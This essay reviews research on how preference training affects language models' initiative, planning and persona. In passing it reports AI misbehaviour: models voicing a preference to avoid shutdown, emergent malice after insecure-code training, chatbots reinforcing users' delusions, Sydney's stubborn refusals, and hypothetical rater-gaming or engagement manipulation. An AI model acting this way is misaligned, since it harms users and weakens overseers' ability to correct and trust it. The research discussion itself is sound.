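- A *follow-up* asks for more about something the speaker has understood, such as whether a person who is changing jobs is happy about the new position.

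In this reference, clarifications and follow-ups count as initiative when they help the user. Acknowledgements do not, so an average over all three is only a rough measure of initiative.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English, or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write its own next message. GPT-4 labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages. On conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored an average F1 of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

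The researchers measured how often each act occurred (the base rate) and how well the model's choices agreed with the person's. Agreement matters because a model that asked a question in every message would have a high base rate but be very annoying. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. When two professional counsellors independently continued the same 50 conversations, their agreement averaged only about 37.5, so 100 is not a realistic target.

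On average across the collections and acts, messages from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human speakers' messages to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, the human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9 per cent of their messages, compared with 10.8 per cent for the model. The supporters asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of their messages, and the model never did.

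GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4 per cent of messages, about as often as people did. This suggests that something in the newer procedure reduced follow-up questions, but OpenAI has not published enough about either model to identify the cause. Shaikh and colleagues therefore turned to open models, whose training they could control or at least know.

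They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on UltraChat, a collection of example dialogues. They saved ten checkpoints and had each one continue the emotional support conversations. Agreement with the human supporters did not correlate with the amount of supervised fine-tuning. They then took the checkpoint with the best agreement and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preferences, again saving ten checkpoints. Agreement fell for all three acts as DPO training went on. Its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

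The frequencies in this experiment are less clear. Follow-ups fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent of messages after DPO, each figure with an error margin of about 3 points. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent and clarifications from 0.5 to 0.9. DPO made the Mistral model worse at grounding where a person would have, but it did not reduce every grounding act.

For a second test, the researchers used existing versions of Llama 7B that developers had trained on human preferences, some with DPO and some with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act.

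| | Human supporters | Llama 7B | With SFT | With SFT and DPO | With SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 27.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Clarifications | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the three acts, the base rate was 7.0 per cent lower in relative terms after PPO than after SFT alone, and agreement with people was 39.0 per cent lower. Follow-ups, the behaviour that matters most here, fell by about a fifth, but a rise in clarifications made the average fall in base rate smaller. That rise means little, because it amounts to about four extra clarifications in a test of roughly 1,100 messages per model. After DPO, the base rate fell by an average of 12.1 per cent and agreement by 42.5 per cent, while follow-ups fell by about a quarter.

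SFT left the rate of follow-ups almost unchanged, which fits the Mistral result. Before any of this training, Llama 7B already asked follow-ups only about half as often as people did. Most of the gap therefore existed before preference training, which widened it.

Questions were rare in the training data as well. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked a question of any kind in 11.83 per cent of UltraChat samples and 18.35 per cent of UltraFeedback samples. Within UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77 per cent of the preferred replies and 18.35 per cent of the rejected ones. (The paper gives 18.35 per cent for both all samples and rejected replies, and the figure is unlikely to be exactly right for both.) Training on these pairs teaches a model that replies with questions are more often rejected than preferred.

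If questions occurred independently in the two replies of each pair, the reply with a question would win about 42 per cent of the comparisons where the other had none. Under the reweighting formula, a preference of that size would reduce a habit found in 20 per cent of replies to about 11 per cent with β at 0.5, and to under 1 per cent with β at 0.1. The Mistral model's follow-ups fell much less than the formula predicts with β at 0.1. Its training may have stopped well short of the ideal solution, or the questions that lost in UltraFeedback may have been unlike those a counsellor asks.

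ChatGPT could still ask questions after preference training. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, but not to excess, its follow-ups rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of messages, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Its agreement with the supporters on when to follow up doubled to 26.4 but stayed below the agreement between the two counsellors, and its agreement on when to clarify was no better than chance. The prompt therefore changed how often ChatGPT asked much more than it improved the timing of its questions.

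### Questions in real conversations

In the Grounding Gaps experiments, the model played a counsellor or teacher. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead examined logs of ordinary use from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. A language model labelled each turn.

Users asked for clarification in about 6 per cent of their turns and the chatbots in about 2 per cent. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. Shaikh and colleagues describe these results as a difference between humans and language models, but they also reflect the different roles of user and assistant. In MultiWOZ, a third set of logs, a person played the assistant and also asked for clarification in only about 2 per cent of turns.

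A rate of 2 per cent was apparently enough in MultiWOZ, where users had to correct the assistant in 3 per cent of their turns, compared with 18 per cent in the chatbot logs. In WildChat, 12 per cent of conversations showed signs of trouble in the user's first turn, and after one such turn, the next had a 30 per cent chance of showing trouble too. The chatbots might have prevented some of these corrections by asking first. However, MultiWOZ conversations concern fairly standard tasks, and the researchers caution against comparing the collections directly.

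The study also includes a benchmark, RIFTS, of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. The researchers trained a model to predict how a user would continue after each message, and used its predictions to decide whether a good assistant should clarify, ask a follow-up or just answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and four other models from 2024 and early 2025 chose the right kind of response for 96 per cent of the messages that needed only an answer, but for only about 2 per cent of those that needed a clarification or follow-up.

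That second figure probably overstates the problem. One of the messages that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The prediction model was also only moderately accurate. Still, when its predictions determined which extra instruction to add to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 per cent on the whole benchmark, compared with an average of 23 per cent for the models without such help. Like ChatGPT in the counselling role, Llama could ask questions when instructed to.

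All the chatbots in the logs were already fully trained, so we cannot tell from the logs which part of training made them unlikely to ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues mention research in which models were biased towards following instructions before they were trained to do so, probably because their pretraining data included many instructional articles.

### Changing what the training rewards

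If single-turn rating discourages questions, a reward that counts later turns should encourage them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factual questions that people had interpreted differently. A simulated user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The researchers preferred whichever first reply led to the right answer for more users, or the direct answer if there was a tie. They trained Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on these preferences. All three matched users' expected answers better than when trained on ordinary single-turn preferences, with F1 scores 4 to 5 per cent higher.

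In a larger test, *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with writing documents, programming and mathematics. To score a reply, the system simulated the next turns of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and rated the resulting conversation. By default, it simulated two turns ahead and averaged over three continuations. A conversation scored well if it achieved the user's goal, another model judged it to be interactive, and the user did not have to read and write too much.

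A programming example shows how the rewards differ. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words but left several details open. One reply gave complete code and, on its own initiative, converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user did not want. The other reply asked about these choices first. A model that scored only the immediate reply's helpfulness rated the complete code higher. A check of whether the reply solved the task gave both zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward took the next two or three turns into account, the question scored much higher.

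In the most direct test of the single-turn explanation, Wu and colleagues then trained models on the document task with each kind of reward. Models trained with the forward-looking reward produced better documents, were more interactive, and used less text than those trained with rewards based only on the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards included the same terms for interactivity and length as the forward-looking one and still gave worse results, so the gain did not come merely from a bonus for interactivity.

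In the full comparison, the baselines were the original Llama model and the same model prompted to be proactive. Averaged over the three tasks, the best trained version improved task performance by 18.5 per cent and interactivity by 46.3 per cent over the better of the two. The simulated conditions favoured a model that asks questions, because the simulated user was told to be vague at first and the judge of interactivity gave its highest mark to an assistant that asked all the relevant questions.

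The researchers therefore also ran a study with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants, without knowing which, over at least eight turns. Participants who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the original Llama, and took 10.4 per cent less time. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The model with the proactive prompt repeated questions to some participants, and working with it took longer than working with the trained model. The paper's appendix also gives a system prompt asking for a proactive assistant. If the trained model ran with that prompt, the prompt may explain part of its advantage over the original Llama, though less of its advantage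 over the version with a proactive prompt.

The new habit carried over to a different kind of task, answering questions about short texts. The trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original. But rewarding initiative can also encourage too much of it. The trained model directly answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions, compared with 90 per cent for the original.

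Trainers can also reward questions directly. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for formatting clarifying questions correctly and for their quality, as judged by another model, but not for completing the task. In simulated bookings, its task completion rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent, and conversations did not get longer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, completed 44.1 per cent. The researchers built the training conversations from MultiWOZ, the same collection used for the test, which probably helped the trained model.

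These experiments show that the same kind of algorithm that is supposed to suppress initiative can increase it when the reward is different, but they do not show that ordinary preference training had suppressed it beforehand. Wu and colleagues, for example, did not compare Llama before and after its original preference training.

### A narrower range of replies

Preference training also makes a model's replies more alike, which users might mistake for a loss of initiative. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT and after RLHF on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models gave less varied replies by several measures, but they performed better on prompts unlike those in their training, especially very unfamiliar ones.

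The reweighting formula suggests a reason. Suppose ten replies start out equally likely, with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Most raters would struggle to tell neighbouring replies apart. With β at 0.5, the best reply's probability rises from 10 to 21 per cent. With β at 0.1, it rises to 63 per cent, and the five lowest-scoring replies share less than 1 per cent. A model trained with the lower β will usually give the same reply, even though the raters thought several others almost as good.

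This narrowing need not remove initiative, because the favoured reply could be a question. But rare behaviour may be at a disadvantage, since RLHF scores only replies that the model writes. If the model asks a question once in a thousand attempts, training can rarely reward one, even if the raters would have liked it.

A review of the method, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), adds that the narrowing affects a model's estimates of its own accuracy. Before post-training, the probability a model gives an answer often matches how often such answers are right. After RLHF this match can weaken, as probability shifts towards answers that were already likely. That could matter for initiative, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one reading of a vague request shows little sign that it needs to ask what the user meant. Human preferences are not the only possible cause of the narrowing,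 since *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the loss of variety in models whose rewards come from automatic checks.

### Questions as a measure of agency

The evidence for a decline in initiative applies only to asking questions. Offering unrequested help is also initiative, and the chatbots that Shaikh and colleagues examined gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ. Much of this extra material was probably padding, but some of it must have helped. If raters like long and complete replies, preference training may lead a model to volunteer more information while it asks fewer questions.

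The studies provide even less evidence about intent. A clarifying question usually serves the user's stated goal, so an observer can predict it without assuming that the model has a goal of its own. CollabLLM's training made Llama take more initiative by asking more questions, but it did not make the model more like Sydney, which showed apparent intent without initiative when it refused to translate a tweet.

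A question in the opening turns does not test persistence, which depends on what happens after an obstacle. Raters could still affect persistence, because the conversations they see may include a user saying no. If they mark down replies that keep pressing the user after that, the formula predicts that the model will learn to stop. That would remove the stubbornness Sydney showed about the date of the *Avatar* film. It might not affect how many times a model tries to fix a failing program, because raters who judge one reply to one message may never see repeated attempts. Measuring those attempts requires tasks long enough for a model to fail and try again.

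## The view that preference training makes models more goal-directed

Opposed to the suppression claim is the view that preference training makes a language model *more* goal-directed, because it rewards the model for where a reply ends up as well as for how each word reads. The argument runs as follows:

1. Text prediction scores each token given the text before it.
2. RLHF scores the whole reply.
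3. RLHF therefore credits an early token with what it makes possible later in the reply.
4. A model that prepares early for the later parts of a reply earns more reward, so training favours planning across the reply.
5. A model that plans in this way is more goal-directed than one that does not.

We can tell from the algorithms alone what is scored in each kind of training. Whether networks respond by learning to plan is an empirical question, and whether planning a reply amounts to pursuing a goal depends on what the plan is for.

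### How an early word earns credit for a later one

During text prediction, the model trains on text that already exists. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the writer used. The model's predictions do not affect the text that follows.

In the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, the model writes the text itself. The simplest kind of update pushes the log-probability of every token in the reply up or down in proportion to

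R − b

where R is the reward for the whole reply and b is the average reward for replies to that prompt. The first word gets the same push as the last. DPO also compares complete replies, so it too adjusts an opening according to what followed it.

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. A model starts 60 per cent of its replies by remarking that 91 is odd and the other 40 per cent by trying small divisors. After the remark, it usually declares 91 prime and gets the right answer (91 is 7 × 13) only 10 per cent of the time. When it starts with divisors, it is right 80 per cent of the time. If these proportions match the training text, training on text prediction does not push the model to change them. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the reweighting formula, with β at 0.5, raises the share of replies that start with divisors from 40 to 71 per cent. Neither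 opening is a mistake in itself, so the difference in reward comes entirely from what follows.

Text prediction encourages some foresight. People plan much of what they write, so a model that works out why a detective story mentions a locked window on the first page will predict the last page better. Training also adjusts the network's computation at one position partly by how much it helps with predictions at later positions. But RLHF adds a reward for choosing a sentence because it leads to a good result, which text prediction can't provide because the model doesn't choose what comes next.

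### Alex Turner's objection

Reinforcement learning researchers call whatever their training produces an "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, a LessWrong post, Alex Turner, who studied the theory of reinforcement learning for his doctorate, argues that this word has led people to assume that trained models are agentic instead of investigating whether they are. Researchers already used it in 1995, before the era of deep learning, so it can't reflect any discovery about how large neural networks work inside. He prefers "policy", a neutral term for a rule that takes in an observation, such as the conversation so far, and returns probabilities for the possible outputs, such as the next token. On his view, we can learn whether RLHF makes a policy plan or pursue goals only from evidence about the trained policy, not from the fact that RLHF uses a reinforcement learning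 algorithm.

Turner considered several reasons for thinking that reinforcement learning produces agents and found most of them weak. One is that it works well for video games and robots, which seem to call for autonomy. Another is that it can reinforce behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, though he thought this might only mean that it provides training in more situations. He still leaned towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from pretraining in the pursuit of goals, but he did not think this conclusion followed automatically.

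The whole-reply argument partly avoids this objection, because it relies on how RLHF assigns credit and not on what the result is called. But rewarding good outcomes does not necessarily produce a model that foresees them. In the example of 91, the model produced both openings many times during training, and RLHF reinforced the one that more often led to the right answer. The trained model needs only a habit of starting with division when a question mentions primes, which it could have without internally representing how the reply will end.

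One reader of Turner's post replied that reinforcement learning leaves more room for goals to develop than text prediction does. Text prediction corrects the model at every token, so training soon penalises an internal goal that interferes with the next prediction. Reinforcement learning often gives a single judgement after many steps, and a model may get no reward until it learns useful intermediate steps, which an internal goal could help to organise. The argument applies less strongly to RLHF than to a robot learning a backflip, because a fine-tuned model already writes acceptable replies before RLHF begins and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from them.

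### A horizon of one reply

Even if RLHF teaches planning, the model may plan only to the end of its reply, because that is where a standard episode ends. The forward-looking rewards of CollabLLM would extend the horizon by a few turns, but most preference training does not use them. A habit of planning within replies might carry over to longer tasks, but the scoring does not ensure that it will.

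Measurements of how far ahead models look suggest even shorter horizons. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to read information from a model's hidden states, the internal activity from which it computes the next token. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens while models reasoned through problems. For the next two steps, the right token was among a probe's top five guesses more than half the time, but longer-range foresight appeared only in tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern.

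*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that the signal of future tokens weakened sharply with distance when models generated random samples, but grew much stronger as the model's own output accumulated in its context. A model may therefore seem to be following a plan it made at the start when it is inferring a pattern from what it has already written.

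### Worse prediction and recurring phrases

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed case that RLHF teaches models to plan their replies. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, they distinguish a *world model*, which predicts what comes next in any document, from an *agent model*, which produces text to achieve something. They argue that RLHF turns world models into agent models, which makes them worse at prediction.

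They compared Llama 2 with two models that developers had made from it, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and compared the base version of OLMo, an open model, with its RLHF version. The test was next-token prediction on nine collections of text:

| Kind of text | Collections |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | Wikipedia, web pages from C4, scientific papers |
| Text newer than the models | BBC news, recent scientific papers |
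| Instructions with replies | Humpback |
| Conversations with assistants | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections, OASST1 |

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than the base models they came from, not only on Wikipedia but also, more surprisingly, on conversations with assistants, which resemble the material used in preference training.

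Li and colleagues tested whether RLHF had hidden the ability to predict text without damaging it. They trained both the base and RLHF models further on text from each collection, and the RLHF models still predicted worse. The researchers concluded only that the ability is not trivial to recover, since longer training or a different method might restore it.

Li and colleagues found that the RLHF-trained chat versions of Llama 2 were worse than the base models at ranking possible next words. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because putting too much probability on the top-ranked words doesn't change their order. The researchers had each model predict the last word of a story passage and counted how many wrong words it ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 for the base 7B model to 10.0 for its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B models.

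The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. When they continued something they had written, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models keep to text where they can predict what they will write next, and that this helps them produce long, coherent replies.

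They then looked for the plans in the replies themselves. They gave each model 80 prompts, such as a request to explain the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and collected 100 replies to each. RLHF reduces variety in general, so they let the RLHF models choose from a wider range of likely tokens than the base models. This made the two sets of replies about equally varied in their short word sequences.

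The RLHF replies still had far more long phrases in common. For the average prompt, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 replies, and about a quarter of the replies shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The researchers aligned the replies with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They labeled as *anchor spans* all passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same point in at least a fifth of the replies. In the RLHF models, several anchor spans recurred word for word in the same order, with more varied text between them, like the headings of an outline. The base Llama 2 70B had no anchor spans in the same examples.

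Why would training to act produce such an outline? Li and colleagues answer with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of a situation in reinforcement learning:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is a choice of what to write. R is the immediate reward, P is the chance that the choice leads to the text s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Planning is useless if every choice leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and it can achieve more when choices have more influence over what follows. Planning is hard for a base model because its later tokens are so unpredictable. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking a reply off course, only about 5 per cent of 300-token replies stay on course. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 74 per cent do. Li and colleagues propose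 that a preference-trained model returns to familiar phrases because it can reliably continue from them, and that any successful agent of limited size would have to give up some breadth of prediction in the same way.

The measurements are convincing evidence of how the models differ, but weaker evidence of planning. A phrase can recur because the model learned it as a stock phrase, without choosing earlier words in order to reach it. The overlap was greatest near the beginnings and ends of replies, where stock introductions and conclusions are common. Li and colleagues also found that probes could predict the next few tokens more accurately from the RLHF model's hidden states than from the base model's, but they acknowledge that any predictor would do better on more predictable text. The comparison also lacks a version of each model with supervised fine-tuning alone, so it can't show how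 much of the change came from preference training.

### Later tests of planning

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) studied the narrowing of replies in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a year after Holtzman worked on *Predicting vs. Acting*. They estimated how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Post-training reduced this number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some replies. They thought that if later text becomes more predictable, the model might have a plan to follow.

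Some of their results are evidence against planning as the cause of the narrowing. The difference between base and post-trained models was largest, about tenfold, when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gives a model little to plan. A base model's choices also narrowed when a post-trained model supplied a few words at points where the base model was unsure, mostly near the beginning. In one series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of choices from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to 2.17. In OLMo-2 13B, however, DPO narrowed the choices more than fine-tuning did. Much of the concentration that Li and colleagues attributed to acting towards a goal may therefore come from learning the usual style of an assistant.

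Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and observing what it writes. A model that plans a rhyming couplet should prepare for the last word of the second line before reaching it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's the plan?*, using 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They computed the average difference in hidden states between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added it to the model's hidden state at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote of a place "where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "bathed in a golden light". The change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

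The researchers also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. It still supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it. Every model showed some planning by these tests, including the base models, but the instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher. Maar and colleagues cite *Predicting vs. Acting* when they suggest that post-training may strengthen planning. But the instruction-tuned models were also better at rhyming, which correlated with every measure of planning, so some of the increase may reflect a better grasp of the task.

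Nainani, Watts and colleagues (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming problems. They counted a model as planning for a later token if part of its internal activity represented that token in advance, and if suppressing that activity both changed the words before the token and removed the token from the output. Of 60 problems that the tuned model solved, they could classify 24. The tuned model planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned.

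In one of the base model's failures, the task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both versions prepared early for the "2" in this formula, but the base model also prepared for a minus sign from a wrong formula, which it then wrote. When the researchers suppressed the activity representing the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines existing planning rather than creating it. The figures exaggerate the difference between the versions because the researchers selected problems that the tuned model could solve, and the problems that involved planning may also have been harder.

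The probe results in *Predicting vs. Acting* look weaker in light of *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which shows that a probe can find information about future words that the model never uses to choose its present ones. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases, but in every other model the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line instead of using the information at the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than simple word frequencies did.

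Later work therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Post-training seems to help models carry out short plans within a text, but base models make such plans too. As in the original comparison, the tuned models had received other training besides preference training, so it is unclear whether scoring whole replies caused the improvement.

### A plan for a text and a goal in the world

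Planning a text also requires much less than pursuing a goal in the world. Suppose a user asks for a letter demanding a refund for a broken kettle. The model may anticipate from the first line that the letter will end with a deadline, and choose the earlier sentences to lead up to it. That plan succeeds once the letter is complete, and nobody can obstruct it, because the model writes every word. But the shop decides whether the user gets the money. A model pursuing the refund would have to notice a refusal, try something else, and stop once the shop had paid.

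A person or system pursuing a goal in the world reaches the same result by different means as circumstances change. Anchor spans instead show the model repeating the same phrases in the same order across many replies. To find out whether the model has a goal beyond the text, a researcher would need to change the situation so that the usual phrases no longer work, and see whether the model finds others that do. The falling-tower test of persistence comes closer to this, because the model has to decide what to do after the tower collapses.

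In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models a task and part of a plan, followed by a message from the simulated environment. Some messages reported expected progress, and others reported an event that made part of the plan useless. Bad news increased the number of plausible next tokens, but less so in models with heavier post-training. Random noise also increased it, so the increase alone doesn't show that a model is revising its plan. The smaller increase in heavily post-trained models doesn't show that they stick to failed plans either, since they might settle quickly on a good alternative. The experiment didn't measure whether the models finished the task.

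The reward in RLHF creates a similar limit, because raters see the letter about the kettle but never learn whether the shop paid. If scoring whole replies gives the model anything like a goal, the most direct candidate is to write a letter that raters will like. That goal could still have effects outside the conversation, for example if the model learned to make a weak letter *look* persuasive. But this would not show that the model wanted the refund, or anything else that happens after the reply ends.

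A model's statements about its own goals do not fill this gap. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, reports that earlier questionnaire tests found a stronger stated preference for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF, but cautions that such a preference in his own multiple-choice test does not demonstrate a motive or intention. Such answers also need not change in one direction as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports that OLMo-3 favoured subgoals useful for almost any aim more often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, but less often after RLVR than at either earlier stage.

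## The view that training changes the character a model plays

On a third view, a base model can portray many characters, some driven and some passive, and post-training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. The question "is the model less agentic?" then has no single answer, because it could be about the network, the assistant, or the other characters the network can still portray. By contrast, the suppression claim and its opposite both treat agency as something a model has more or less of after training.

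### One model, many speakers

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model has no default personality and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives the example of a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and what he would do to get it. David's pursuit of the job is no reason to conclude that the model wanted it.

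A model's average behaviour therefore depends on which speakers it portrays as well as on how each of them behaves:

P(persists) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(persists | character)

Suppose that, after a user says no, a base model continues as a stubborn speaker 30 per cent of the time and as a compliant one 70 per cent of the time. If stubborn speakers try again in 80 per cent of cases and compliant ones in 10 per cent, the model persists in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent of cases. If training cuts the share of stubborn speakers to 2 per cent, the model persists in only 11 per cent of cases, even though each kind of speaker behaves as before. Someone who saw only the totals might think the model had lost some ability to persist.

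The blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version of this view in a January 2023 piece quoted in the course material for Lambert's RLHF Book. He wrote that if trainers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it ends up as one that "only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, honest and harmless). That was an exaggeration, since users can still get a trained chatbot to play other characters, such as a pirate. Outside the chat format, the assistant may not appear at all. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

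### How developers specified the assistant

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers left much of the assistant's character undefined. A base model predicts what a speaker will say by drawing on text from similar speakers, but when developers first wanted a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant had ever written anything. In 2021, Anthropic researchers made a rudimentary one by putting fourteen example conversations before the user's question.

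Later training pushed the character to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those traits don't determine whether it has projects of its own, or what it does when a user changes the subject halfway through a task. According to nostalgebraist, the model has to fill in the rest. As people wrote about ChatGPT and its competitors, their descriptions entered the training text of later models and gave those models more to imitate. Human feedback is therefore directly responsible for an assistant's passivity only if raters preferred it. The assistant might also be passive because the model took passivity to be typical of a helpful machine, or because earlier chatbots had been passive.

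Another essay, *llms roleplay characters*, claims that the major developers other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making the assistant a coherent character, though this is hard to verify from outside. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many different characters would behave acceptably throughout training. The reader was thinking of deceptive characters, but the point also applies to persistence. Suppose one assistant would try a second timetable after a failed search and another would give up. If every search in training succeeds, both earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them the model ends up portraying.

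The default may also be less uniform than it was. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports a subjective impression that assistants are getting less coherent even as the models become more capable. If that impression is right, a single test conversation is a less reliable guide to a newer assistant than to an older one.

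### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks and colleagues summarize the view in two claims. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then elicits and refines one of these, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including nostalgebraist, and collect the evidence for it.

Some of that evidence comes from narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere. Researchers trained models to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary code, and the models then began to express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if training taught them to portray the sort of character who would sabotage a user's program than if they had learned only a coding habit. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, training on the same replies did not have this effect, since doing what someone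 asks is not a sign of malice.

Researchers identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that largely controls this wider misbehaviour. The pattern also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Other researchers found an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the current speaker resembles an assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Steering a trained model away from the assistant end makes it respond as if it were not an AI. Emotional conversations can push a model in the same direction, and Anthropic's *assistant axis* article describes chatbots that adopt evil alter egos or reinforce users' delusions.

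None of this shows that the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. Marks and colleagues define agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to achieve the preferred outcome. They ask whether all of an AI assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant character, and describe a range of possible answers.

At one extreme is the view that the network has no goals of its own and runs its characters as an operating system runs programs. At the other is the view that the network is a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Colin Fraser, whom Willison (2025) quotes, holds something like the second view. He says Claude is a fictional character and what really exists is a shoggoth that writes whatever is statistically likely to please the raters.

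Marks and colleagues also imagine an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose trainers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network could learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The conversation as a whole would seem intended to hold the user's attention, even though no character in it was trying to do so.

One of their experiments suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model gets a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, the model has to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, including some with the sides reversed,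 it gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

The missing word was part of the user's text, so the Assistant was not speaking. Even so, assuming that the model favours harmless tasks would have predicted the result better than assuming a fair coin. By that measure, post-training *increased* apparent intent, but it may not have given the network a goal. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits could have leaked into everything the model writes, which would be compatible with the operating-system view.

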